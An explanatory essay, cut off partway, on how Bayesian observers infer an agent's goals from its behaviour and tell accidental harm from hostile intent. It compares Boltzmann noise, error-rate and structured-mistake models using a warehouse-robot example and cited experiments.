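# How models of noise and mistakes let an observer explain harm as accident

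## How an observer infers goals from behaviour

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does, and people do it constantly. Someone who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one probably prefers Mexican food, and probably knew the truck was there. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce inverse planning, a standard account of goal inference in cognitive science. On this account, the observer has a rough theory that agents weigh what they stand to gain against the effort required, and tend to take the better option. The observer uses this theory to work backwards from a choice to the wants and beliefs that would have produced it. Some AI systems that reason about people use the same idea.

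Goals are harder to infer when an action does damage. A walk to a food truck is good evidence of taste because few people end up at the wrong truck by mistake. But agents often cause harm without meaning to, so an observer has to assume something about how often, and in what ways, agents fail to serve their own goals. This assumption matters in practice. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, argues for holding the makers of agents that cause harm intentionally to a higher standard than the makers of agents that cause it negligently or by accident. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI agents deployed to cause harm from those that cause it unexpectedly while doing a legitimate task. The people affected usually have little evidence besides the behaviour. When an agent probes a company's servers, for instance, the company has a log of the requests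 but can't see who sent the agent.

### A robot, an aisle and a stack of boxes

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a warehouse. It can take a narrow aisle and knock over boxes that another robot has stacked there, or it can take a detour around the shelves. An observer sees it take the aisle and knock over the boxes, and must judge whether that was an accident.

Such a problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in their review of the field, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A *state* describes the situation, here the positions of the robots, the parcel and the boxes. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, here "aisle" or "detour". For each state and action, a table gives the probability of each next state. The *reward function* represents what the robot wants by assigning a number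 to each action in each state. The *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that the robot uses to pick an action in each state.

Rewards cover only the present moment, and the boxes fall some way down the aisle. To compare the two routes one needs the *value* of an action, written Q, which counts what comes later as well:

Q(state, action) = reward now + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future, and the value of the next state is the Q of the best action available there. The definition is recursive, and working back from the end of the journey to the start gives every action a single number. A robot that considered only the reward for its first metre might prefer the aisle, but the aisle's Q also includes the penalty for the collision.

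A choice depends only on the differences between Q-values, so adding ten to the value of both routes would not change the robot's behaviour. Rawat and Rust show that even an observer who knows the full policy can recover only these differences, not the levels of the Q-values. We can therefore set the detour's value to zero and measure the aisle's value relative to it. Suppose the aisle is worth −2 to a benign robot that knows about the boxes, and +1 to a hostile one.

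*Help or Hinder*, by Ullman, Baker and colleagues, defines hostility in a way that fits the warehouse robots well. In its model, a social agent's reward is the other agent's expected reward multiplied by a weight, minus the social agent's own costs. The social agent is a helper if the weight is positive and a hinderer if it is negative. In the experiment, 20 adults watched short films of a large and a small agent moving around a maze, and judged whether the large one was after a flower or a tree, or was helping or hindering the small one. The model's predictions correlated closely with people's judgements of hindering, at 0.81. But the design left very little room for accidents, because the large agent's moves never failed and the experimenters told participants that every agent knew the layout of the maze. People can evidently recognise obstruction when mistakes have been ruled out, but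 in a warehouse mistakes remain possible.

### Bayes' rule over goals

Before the collision, say, the observer thinks there is a 5% chance that the robot is hostile. As odds that is 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19. Bayes' rule says how the odds should move once the robot has taken the aisle:

P(hostile | aisle) / P(benign | aisle) = [P(aisle | hostile) / P(aisle | benign)] × [P(hostile) / P(benign)]

The last bracket is the prior odds, 1 to 19. The bracket before it is the ratio of two *likelihoods*, where a likelihood is the probability of the observed action if a given hypothesis about the actor is true. If hostile robots were twice as likely as benign ones to take the aisle, the odds of hostility would rise to 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5%. The two explanations would be equally probable if the ratio were 19.

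People seem to assign a low prior probability to malice. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues gave 100 participants versions of the trolley problem, in which a man throws a switch that saves the people on one track and kills whoever is on the other. Their model matched the participants' answers with a 10% prior chance that the man wanted as many deaths as possible and, if he did not, a 5% chance for each track that he wanted the people on it dead. In every version, participants were more willing to say that he acted to save people than that he acted to kill people, although his action did both.

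In their trolley work, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues count an outcome as intended only if removing it from the actor's decision problem would change the plan. If a robot whose goals didn't involve the boxes drove through them because the aisle was shorter, the broken boxes would be a foreseen side effect by this test. Most people would still blame whoever ran the robot. The two-robot example leaves out this case and keeps to two hypotheses so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

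How much an observer can learn from an action depends on what the actor would have done with a different goal. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, the founding paper of the approach, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) had 16 people watch a dot travel around a wall towards one of three marked goals. When the wall was solid, the early part of the path fitted two of the goals about equally well. When the dot took the same path around a wall with a gap in it, viewers rated one of those two goals less likely, because an agent heading there would have gone through the gap.

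### Two names for one calculation

Baker and colleagues say that "inverse planning" and "inverse reinforcement learning" are both fair descriptions of this task. The second name comes from machine learning, where Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This appealed to engineers because rewards are hard to write down by hand, while examples of people doing the job well are often plentiful. One team used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn what drivers and other travellers care about in a route, which Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application.

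In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir apply the rule above to reward functions instead of "hostile" and "benign". They start with a prior over reward functions, treat an expert's actions as evidence, and end with a probability for each reward function.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that makes the behaviour approximately optimal, from Bayesian inverse planning, which treats the behaviour as the output of a planner that may have limited powers and inverts that planner. Cognitive scientists then check the result against human judgements, whereas engineers tend to use it to train a machine. Economists use a version called dynamic discrete choice to predict how people would respond to a new tax or rule. The labels matter little for telling accident from intent, since every version with a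 probabilistic observer needs the probability of the action given the goal. In the warehouse example, the difficult term is P(aisle | benign), the probability that a robot with a benign goal would still knock over its neighbour's boxes.

### Four ways to do harm without wanting to

The answer depends on which mistakes an agent can make. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) lists four failings that people readily recognise in one another: acting unintentionally, failing to plan ahead, holding false beliefs and lacking knowledge. It links them to the ability to forgive unintended harm. Any of the four could explain why a benign robot is in the aisle.

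A *slip* is an executed action that differs from the intended one. For example, the robot has a sound goal and reasons correctly in choosing the detour, but a wheel skids and the robot ends up among the boxes.

In a *planning failure* the robot has the facts but does not think far enough ahead. It knows where the boxes are, but it plans only a few metres at a time, and by the time it takes them into account the aisle is too narrow to turn around in. Alanqary and colleagues give the everyday example of locking yourself out because you did not think about your keys. They add that what happens next can help to distinguish this from a slip. Someone who turns back for the keys after one step out of the door has probably just made a false step, while someone who gets as far as the bus stop had a bad plan.

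A *false belief* can cause a competent planner to make mistakes. The robot's map shows an empty aisle because the boxes arrived after the last update. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a harmless case. A student walks past a Korean food truck, looks around the corner of a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he had wanted Mexican food and had wrongly expected to find it around the corner. A model in which the actor always knows the true state of the world cannot represent that explanation.

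*Ignorance* is similar to false belief, except that the robot has no information about the aisle, right or wrong. If we write a belief as a set of probabilities over possible states, as the 2017 model does, a false belief puts most of the probability on a state that isn't the actual one, while ignorance spreads it across the possible states. A robot that is unsure might therefore have reason to slow down and look, but a robot that is confidently wrong has no such reason.

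The four sources of error affect behaviour at different points. A slip makes the robot execute a different action from the one it chose. A planning failure makes it compute Q incorrectly. With false belief or ignorance, the robot computes Q correctly from wrong inputs, so a benign robot can rate the aisle above the detour even though the aisle is worth −2 to it. In all four cases, the robot has the same benign reward function, and the observer sees it go down the aisle and the boxes fall.

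### An observer who allows for no mistakes

An observer whose model leaves out noise and mistakes assumes that every robot knows the warehouse, computes Q correctly, picks the action with the highest value and carries it out. Rawat and Rust note that such an optimiser generally has a single best action in each state, so its policy contains no randomness.

The benign robot compares −2 with 0 and always takes the detour. The hostile robot compares +1 with 0 and always takes the aisle. Hence P(aisle | benign) = 0 and P(aisle | hostile) = 1, and after one collision

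P(hostile | aisle) = (0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0) = 1.

The observer is now certain that the robot is hostile. The 5% prior made no difference because it cancels, so any prior above zero, even one in a million, would have given the same result. The size of the numbers didn't matter either. If the aisle were worse for the benign robot by 0.001 instead of 2, so that it had almost no reason to avoid it, the observer would be just as certain, because only the sign matters.

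By the same reasoning, a single detour convinces this observer that the robot is benign. If the robot takes the detour on Monday and the aisle on Tuesday, its behaviour has probability zero under both hypotheses, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. Rawat and Rust use the term "statistical degeneracy" for the general problem that individuals in the same observed state make different choices, which a model of perfect optimisers cannot explain.

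Inverse reinforcement learning began with an observer of this kind. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates the original result that a reward function fits the observed behaviour only if no alternative action ever has a higher Q-value than the action the actor took. Amin and Singh add that a reward function that is the same everywhere always fits, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. So the strict observer, with every reward function open to it, can conclude that the robot broke the boxes because it preferred the aisle or was indifferent between the routes, but not that it broke them by accident.

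The trolley model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues is nearly as strict about actions. It samples a possible set of desires, computes what an actor with those desires would do, and discards the sample if the result differs from what the actor did. How much the actor values the lives on each track varies randomly, but the actor never throws the switch by mistake. That is reasonable for a puzzle that stipulates a deliberate choice, but it would be a poor way to investigate a collision, which may have been an accident.

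So the observer has to give the benign robot some chance of taking the aisle. Baker and colleagues found in 2009 that, in their model, only noise could explain why an agent with one fixed goal would depart from the shortest path. Economists also add a random term, but in their models the actor makes no error and the term represents reasons the observer cannot see, such as an urgent parcel. Some observers assign higher probabilities to actions with higher Q. Others, like the one in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), give the predicted action a probability of 1 − ε and divide the remaining ε among the other actions.

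Researchers disagree about how an observer should model failure. Some think random noise is enough. They assume that actors usually do what serves their goals but sometimes do not, and that an observer who estimates the failure rate about right will interpret most harms correctly. Critics reply that mistakes follow patterns, so the observer must model each kind of failure separately. A robot with an outdated map, for example, will hit the boxes every time it passes. More sceptical researchers argue that behaviour alone can never distinguish mistakes from goals, because a competent agent with a bad goal can act the same way as an incompetent agent with a good one.

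## The view that random noise is enough to account for mistakes

The simplest way to give a benign robot some chance of taking the aisle is to add randomness to its choices. A single number describes how often actors fail, and the observer doesn't ask why a particular robot did. Skidding wheels, old maps and poor planning all count as noise, in the hope that the cause rarely affects the observer's judgment of whether the robot wanted to knock the boxes over.

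Researchers commonly use two versions of this idea. In the Boltzmann model, mistakes are rarer the worse they are for the agent, while in the error-rate model all mistakes are equally likely. An observer can therefore judge the same collision quite differently depending on which model they use.

### The Boltzmann model

In this model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

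P(action | goal) = exp(β × Q(action)) / [sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions]

The formula comes from physics, where it gives the probability that a particle has a certain energy at a certain temperature, which is why β is called the *inverse temperature*. At β = 0, the actor chooses at random. As β grows, the best action becomes more likely, and in the limit the actor always chooses it, as the observer who allows for no mistakes assumes.

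One argument for the exponential starts from the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom that the relative odds of two options should not depend on what else is available. Pitis (2026) sets out the steps in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. The argument also assumes that the odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their Q-values, and that a better action is always more likely than a worse one. Suppose a gap of one unit makes the better action three times as likely. If three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0, the first is three times as likely as the second, and the second is three times as likely as the third, so the first is nine times as likely as the third. Adding gaps multiplies odds, and the only increasing functions with that property are exponentials. β sets the multiplier, and a multiplier of three corresponds to a β of about 1.1.

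The argument holds only when there are at least three actions. With two, as in the warehouse, any rule that favours the better action more strongly as the gap between them widens satisfies the axiom. The exact figures below therefore depend on the observer applying one rule to all choices, including choices among three or more actions.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, reach the same formula from a different starting point. Suppose the observer knows only how much value the actor gives up on average, compared with always choosing the best action. Many probability distributions fit that average. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the most spread-out one, because any other would build in information that the observer doesn't have. So the observer maximises the entropy, −Σ P log P, while holding the average value Σ P × Q fixed and making the probabilities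 add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero for each action gives

log P(action) = β × Q(action) + constant

which is the Boltzmann formula again. The larger the average loss, the smaller β has to be.

The economists' random terms also give exactly Boltzmann's choice probabilities if the actor picks the action with the highest total and the terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided, bell-like curve. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe another derivation, due to Ortega and Braun, in which the actor starts out indifferent and has limited energy for finding out which actions are good.

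For the robot, let β = 1 and keep the earlier values for the aisle, −2 if benign and +1 if hostile. Then

P(aisle | benign) = e⁻² / (e⁻² + 1) = 0.119

P(aisle | hostile) = e / (e + 1) = 0.731

A hostile robot is about 6.1 times as likely as a benign one to take the aisle. Seeing the robot take the aisle therefore raises the odds of hostility from 1:19 to about 6.1:19, and the probability from 5% to 24%. The strict observer was certain of hostility after one collision, but this one still thinks an innocent explanation is about three times as likely as hostility.

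Setting β = 1 has no meaning until we fix the scale of the rewards. Doubling every Q-value and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so, as Pitis points out, we can infer only the product of β and the Q-values from choices.

### How far one parameter goes

Much of the model's appeal is practical. For example, *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes a system that infers goals from written descriptions. The system uses a standard search algorithm to find the lowest cost of reaching each possible goal from each situation. It turns those costs into Boltzmann probabilities, multiplies them along the observed path, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a short list of goals, this gives the exact answer that Bayes' rule requires.

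The formula remains convenient even when exact calculation is infeasible because there are too many possible reward functions to list. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) gives the learning rule for a version with β fixed at 1. The program compares how often real travellers use each stretch of road with how often its current model predicts they will. It then raises the reward of stretches that people use more than predicted and lowers the reward of the others.

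The same formula also covers behaviour other than journeys. If someone compares two robot trajectories and picks one, the observer can treat the pick as a Boltzmann choice between two options. Jeon and colleagues extend this to people who push a robot aside or switch it off, which are choices from an unstated set of options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the Boltzmann model as a link between people's choices and the rewards a machine should learn from them, although it also covers alternatives.

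*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) is better evidence than popularity that the model copes with real mistakes. Earlier work had often left β at 1 or set it by rule of thumb. Ghosal and colleagues instead asked real and simulated people to give feedback for reward functions that the experimenters already knew, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used that β to infer unknown rewards. It worked better than the default, even when the actors had systematic biases that the Boltzmann formula doesn't describe.

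I think this is the strongest empirical argument for the view, because it suggests that a well-chosen noise level can account for many kinds of mistakes. But the comparison was with a poorly chosen noise level.

 It leaves open how much better an observer would do with a correct model of the bias.

Alanqary and colleagues found something similar when they compared models with human judgements. When an agent in a maze took a few false steps and then corrected itself, models with noise only in the actions matched people's judgements slightly better than a fuller model that also allowed for bad plans. The noise-only models did much worse when the agent's plan was bad, and this result is a large part of the case for the next view.

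### The error-rate model

The error-rate model separates what the actor intends from what it does. The robot first settles on its best action. Then, with probability ε, a randomly drawn action replaces it. If the draw covers all n available actions, including the intended one, the probabilities are

P(intended action) = 1 − ε + ε/n

P(any other action) = ε/n

With two routes and ε = 0.1, a benign robot ends up in the aisle with probability 0.05 and a hostile one with probability 0.95. An observer who sees the robot in the aisle therefore multiplies the prior odds of hostility, 1 to 19, by 19, which raises the probability of hostility from 5% to 50%.

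Papers differ on whether the random draw includes the intended action. The standard version in reinforcement learning includes it. Alanqary and colleagues exclude it, so in their model an error always produces a different action. *Agents and Devices* (2018) also gives the optimal action a probability of 1 − ε, but averages over many error rates instead of choosing one. If we exclude the intended action from the robot's draw and keep ε = 0.1, the two probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, and the probability of hostility rises only to 32%. With two actions, an ε of 0.1 when the intended action is excluded is equivalent to an ε of 0.2 when it is included, so anyone who borrows an error rate from a paper needs to know which convention it uses.

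### When the harm is worse

Now suppose the boxes contain glassware, so the aisle is worth −6 instead of −2 to a benign robot, but still +1 to a hostile one.

| Model | Value of the aisle to a benign robot | Chance a benign robot takes it | Chance a hostile robot takes it | Probability of hostility after a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.731 | 24% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | −6 | 0.0025 | 0.731 | 94% |
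| Error rate, ε = 0.1 | −2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 50% |
| Error rate, ε = 0.1 | −6 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 50% |

The Boltzmann observer first thinks the robot is probably innocent, then almost certainly hostile, because a benign robot has so much to lose in the aisle that its presence there is hard to explain. The error-rate observer doesn't change its estimate, because the detour is still the benign robot's best action and every other action has the same small probability. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) also uses a likelihood in which all suboptimal actions in a given state are equally probable, however bad they are.

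Which observer is right depends on what went wrong. A wheel skids on a wet floor just as easily beside glassware as beside towels, so the error-rate model, which leaves out the stakes, seems right for a pure slip. If the robot was choosing carelessly, we would expect it to take more care when more was at risk, as the Boltzmann model predicts. Real accidents often involve both slips and choices, since a careful driver slows down near glass and so skids less.

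The jump to 94% also depends on keeping β fixed as the stakes rise. At β = 1, the benign robot in the original example loses about 0.24 per choice on average. An observer who held that average loss constant, instead of β, would give the benign robot about a 4% chance of taking the aisle past the glassware. If the hostile robot's probability stayed the same, the chance of hostility would be 49%. The maximum-entropy argument justifies the shape of the formula for a given set of options, but it doesn't show that β stays the same from one set to another.

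Effort matters in a similar way. *Moral Dynamics*, by Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, proposes that people infer how much an agent wants to harm someone from how much physical effort it puts into doing so. Suppose that driving down the aisle took extra effort, which lowered the aisle's value by 0.5 for either robot. The aisle would then be worth −2.5 to a benign robot and +0.5 to a hostile one, and the Boltzmann observer's probability of hostility would rise from 24% to 30%. The error-rate observer would again stay at 50%, because each robot would still prefer the same route.

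Both models' results depend on how the observer counts the options. Critics of Luce's axiom have long complained that adding a near-copy of an option distorts the probabilities, and *LESS is More* (2020) addresses this problem for robots that predict human movement. Suppose there are ten equally good detours around the shelves. If the observer lists them separately, the Boltzmann probability of hostility after a collision rises from 24% to 46%, and the error-rate probability rises from 50% to 84%. Grouping similar routes before applying the formula avoids this, but then someone has to decide which routes are similar.

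### Whether the act was a slip

Only the error-rate model can tell the observer how likely it is that the robot meant to enter the aisle. With the draw over both routes, the calculation goes as follows. Benign robots that end up in the aisle account for 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 of all cases, and every one of them got there through a random draw. Hostile robots in the aisle account for another 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. In a small part of those cases, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, a random draw happened to land on the route that the robot wanted anyway. So the probability that a random draw produced the collision is

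(0.0475 + 0.0025) / 0.095 = 53%

The probability of a slip in the strict sense, where the executed action differs from the intended one, is slightly lower, at 50%, because it excludes hostile robots whose random draw matched their intention. If the draw excludes the intended action, both probabilities are 68%.

The Boltzmann model has no such quantity. It goes straight from values to action probabilities, with no intended action that the robot could fail to carry out, so it can represent an unlikely choice but not a slip. The 76% that the Boltzmann observer assigns after the first collision is therefore the probability that the robot is benign, not the probability that the collision was an accident. On the economists' reading, a benign robot in the aisle may have gone there on purpose, for a reason the observer couldn't see. On Ortega and Braun's reading, it didn't spend long enough computing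 its choice. The formula gives the same number on both readings, which is adequate for predicting the next trip but makes it hard to decide whom to blame.

### Predicting human judgements of helping and hindering

People who assign blame also care whether the actor made any difference. *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2026) combines a Boltzmann observer with a model of what would have happened without the actor. In its animations, a red agent tries to reach a star before time runs out, and a blue agent, which can move boxes, tries to help or hinder it. The model infers blue's intention by inverse planning. It then removes blue and simulates red's journey many times, with some noise, to estimate how often the outcome would have been different.

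The first experiment had 200 participants and 30 scenarios. Separate groups of 50 judged blue's intention, what would have happened without blue, how much effort blue had made, and how responsible blue was for the outcome. The model's inferences about intention correlated with people's at 0.93, and its counterfactual predictions at 0.97. Wu and colleagues used the other groups' average answers to predict the responsibility judgments. Predictions from intention and counterfactuals together correlated with those judgments at 0.93, compared with 0.90 for intention alone and 0.68 for counterfactuals alone. Replacing intention with effort in the combined model lowered the correlation to 0.74, which suggests that people use effort mainly as evidence of intention.

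In a second experiment, with 150 participants and 24 scenarios, blue could pretend to help. In one scenario, blue picks up a box as if to clear the way and then leaves it where it is. The model still matched people's judgements of intention at 0.94. Intention and counterfactuals together again predicted responsibility best on average, at 0.92, although counterfactuals alone now did slightly better than intention alone (0.86 against 0.83). For individuals, the combined model was the best fit for only 14 of the 50 people who judged responsibility.

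In the last experiment, 100 participants judged an encounter in which red failed. Half of them had first seen an earlier encounter between the same two agents. On a scale of 0 to 100, this half rated red more responsible for the later failure (72.7 against 44.0), since red should have known what to expect, and blue somewhat less responsible (49.9 against 59.5). Oddly, when blue had hindered red in the same way both times, people who saw both encounters disagreed more about blue's intentions than people who saw only one.

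These results show that a simple noise model can support very good predictions of how people read intentions, but they are weaker evidence about accidents. The agents in the animations always chose the action with the highest value, so Blue never dropped a box by mistake. The noise existed only in the models that the agents and the observer had of one another. Wu and colleagues also studied obstruction, not damage or injury, though they expect counterfactuals to matter for both.

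### What noisy choices reveal

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that noise in an actor's choices can help an observer infer what the actor values. The proof uses an actor with two actions, one worth 0 and the other worth some unknown positive amount. A perfect optimiser always takes the second, whether it is worth 1 or 100, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the amount. A Boltzmann actor takes the second action more often the more it is worth, so an observer who knew β and the exact frequency could work out the amount.

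In the warehouse, perfect benign robots always take the detour, however much they would mind a collision. At β = 1, a robot that values the aisle at −2 takes it on about 12% of trips, and one that values it at −6 does so on about 0.25%. The frequency of these mistakes shows how much each robot cares about the boxes, but an observer needs many trips to estimate it. Noise still weakens the evidence about whether any one collision was hostile.

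Chan and colleagues also tested the idea in simulation. They generated 20 small random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions, and gave the observer a correct model of the actor. With 30 observed steps, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they tried had at least one setting at which the observer inferred the reward better than from a perfectly rational actor. Boltzmann noise with β = 10 ranked third, behind certain degrees of optimism and of a distorted sense of control over chance events.

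The benefit depends on the observer having the right model. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume Boltzmann noise with β = 10 while the actor had some other bias, inference became much worse, and sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In one case, a short-sighted actor heads for a nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further away, and the Boltzmann observer concludes that the actor doesn't much value the larger reward. In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the kind of bias but misjudged its strength still did better than one who put everything down to noise. These results don't contradict Ghosal and colleagues, who fitted β to the actor instead of fixing it in advance.

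## The view that mistakes have structure and must be modelled one by one

Noise models treat the errors on each trip as independent, which is wrong for a robot that keeps hitting the boxes because its map is out of date. At β = 1, each collision multiplies the odds of hostility by 6.1, so the Boltzmann observer's probability of hostility rises from 24% after one collision to 66% after two and 92% after three. But if one bad map caused all three, the observer has counted the same fault three times, because the second and third collisions add very little evidence to the first.

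Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann observer who knows the goal still expects route B on the fifth day, because the model treats each day's choice as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies rather than to single choices. In their version, the commuter picks a rule, with better rules more likely, and sticks to it, so after four days of route A, a fifth is likely. This version predicted real players of Overcooked, a cooking game for two, far better than the ordinary Boltzmann model, although it doesn't explain why people repeat their choices.

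An observer who wants to infer people's goals needs to know why they make mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who allows only for noise will conclude that this person wants to smoke. The observer will still predict tomorrow's behaviour very well, so accurate predictions don't show that the inferred goal is right.

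More data can even make the observer's inference worse. Cundy and Filan simulated a taxi driver who plans in habitual stages, for instance by driving to a familiar spot near the destination and going on from there. As the trips accumulated, a plain Boltzmann observer became increasingly convinced that the driver's true reward function was wrong, while an observer who knew about the habits stayed confident that it was right. Modelling habits helped less on real data. In Wikispeedia, players click from one Wikipedia article to another, and the observer had to pick the player's target out of two candidates. Allowing for a habit of going through well-known pages, such as "United States", raised accuracy from 62% to 66%.

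Researchers who use the Boltzmann model often acknowledge that some mistakes are systematic. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* adopts the model as a common choice that can account for non-systematic deviations, and cites work on systematic ones.

### Goals, plans and actions that go wrong

Alanqary and colleagues have made the most complete attempt to model mistakes one by one. They extend a model from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), in which actors plan a few steps ahead, carry out the plan, and then plan again. In the extended model, an actor can fail at three points.

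Mistakes can begin with the goal. At each step, the actor has a small probability, ε_g, of swapping its real goal for a similar one, or of swapping back if it has already made that error. For example, someone who wants to spell "pear" may try to spell "paer" for a while.

Next comes the plan. If the existing plan still covers the situation, the actor follows it. If the plan has run out, or something unexpected has happened, the actor draws a random search budget, which is the number of situations it will examine before it stops thinking. The distribution makes very short and very long searches unlikely, and with the values that best fitted people's judgements the average budget is about 18. The actor then searches by giving each situation s a score:

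f(s) = cost of getting to s + rough guess at the remaining cost

The actor examines situations with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), so it usually examines promising ones first, and a larger γ makes the search more random. When the budget runs out, the actor heads for the last situation it examined. Many bad plans come from the rough guess. In the maze experiment, the guess did not account for locked doors, so a spot just outside a locked room looked nearly as good as the room itself.

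Last, the actor carries out the planned action with probability 1 − ε_a and otherwise does something else at random. This is the error-rate model again, now confined to slips. The likelihood of a series of actions multiplies the three parts together at every step and adds up the results over everything the observer cannot see:

P(actions | real goal) = Σ over passing goals and plans of Π over steps of [P(passing goal) × P(plan | passing goal) × P(action | plan)]

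There are too many possible plans to compute this sum exactly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate it with a particle filter, which tracks many guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. Alanqary and colleagues used 300 guesses in one experiment and 500 in the other. The program advances every guess by one step, then gives more weight to those that predicted what the actor did. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it drops the weak ones and copies the strong ones. It also revises some guesses, either by trying a goal close to where the actor now stands or by replanning from the point where the guess stopped matching the behaviour. The observer's probability for a goal is the share of the weight held by guesses with that goal. This method takes little computation because the observer never has to plan further ahead than the actor does.

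### The locked gem and the misspelt pear

In the first experiment, Alanqary and colleagues analysed the answers of 18 people who watched 16 films of an agent in a maze. The agent wanted one of three coloured gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key opened one door and then vanished. The films paused now and then so that participants could say which gem the agent wanted.

In one film the agent wants the red gem, which lies behind two doors. It has one key and could collect two more, but it uses its only key on the first door and gets stuck at the second. People recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they knew that the agent could no longer reach it. The full model did the same. The Boltzmann observer instead lowered its probability for the red gem at that moment and raised its probability for the yellow gem, the only one the agent could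 still reach without a key. This observer assumes that the agent has worked out the whole maze, so it treats wasting the key, which puts the red gem out of reach, as evidence that the agent wants something else.

Over all 16 films, the full model's answers correlated with people's at 0.87. The three other models, one without limited planning, one without slips and the Boltzmann model, all did worse. The full model also did best on both kinds of bad plan, those that failed and those that the agent rescued by going back for a key. The noise-only models were slightly ahead only on the films with a few false steps, perhaps because the full model gives some probability to needlessly elaborate explanations of a false step. The model without slips did much worse on those films.

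An earlier pilot by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, with eight participants and ten films, found a wider gap, with 0.89 for the planning model and 0.51 for a Boltzmann observer. The Boltzmann observer did worse partly because of how it handled backtracking. Boltzmann noise makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo its last move for no reason, so when the agent turned round to fetch a key it needed for the blue gem, the Boltzmann observer kept inferring that its goal was the yellow one.

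In their second experiment, Alanqary and colleagues analysed how 27 people inferred which of five words an agent was spelling by stacking lettered blocks. When the agent stacked "paer", people inferred "pear" at once and kept to that answer when it later corrected the order. The Boltzmann observer gave more probability to words like "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.86 overall. It was clearly the best match when the agent had confused its goal, but other models did slightly better for bad plans and slips. The Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on bad plans here, which Alanqary and colleagues suspect is because the agent could undo each one in a move or two.

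Modelling a mistake's structure matters most when the mistake is long or irreversible. A brief mistake looks much like noise, so treating it as noise loses little. Many serious harms are irreversible, which favours the structured view, but the evidence is narrow because the experimenters built the films around the same mistakes that the model contains. The results show that people can infer what someone intended despite these mistakes, but not how common the mistakes are.

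In the block experiment, the full model fit best with a slip rate of only 5%. When Alanqary and colleagues removed either goal confusion or limited planning, the best-fitting slip rate rose to 20%, because slips also had to account for the mistakes that the removed part had explained. In the warehouse example, if the random draw excludes the intended action, one collision raises the probability of hostility from 5% to 50% at a 5% slip rate, but only to 17% at a 20% slip rate. An observer who treats every mistake as a random slip can therefore be too lenient about a single deliberate collision, and can also judge a robot too harshly when it keeps repeating one honest mistake.

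People can guess an agent's goal without knowing what kind of mistake it made. When Alanqary and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake, 81% noticed it in the maze and 70% in the block task, and nobody reported a mistake that wasn't there. But participants correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. Someone who has to decide between carelessness and a mechanical fault also needs to know what kind of mistake it was.

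### Temptation as a term in the likelihood

Some mistakes persist even when the actor knows the facts and has time to think. Evans and colleagues model one of them, hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and more slowly after that. A reward delayed by d days is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value to the actor, where k sets the strength of the bias. With k = 1, the actor prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow. It also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when day 30 arrives it switches to the $100.

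The actor still makes a Boltzmann choice, but the value inside the exponential now contains the bias:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × EU(action, 0))

EU(action, d) = utility now / (1 + k × d) + expected EU of the next action at delay d + 1

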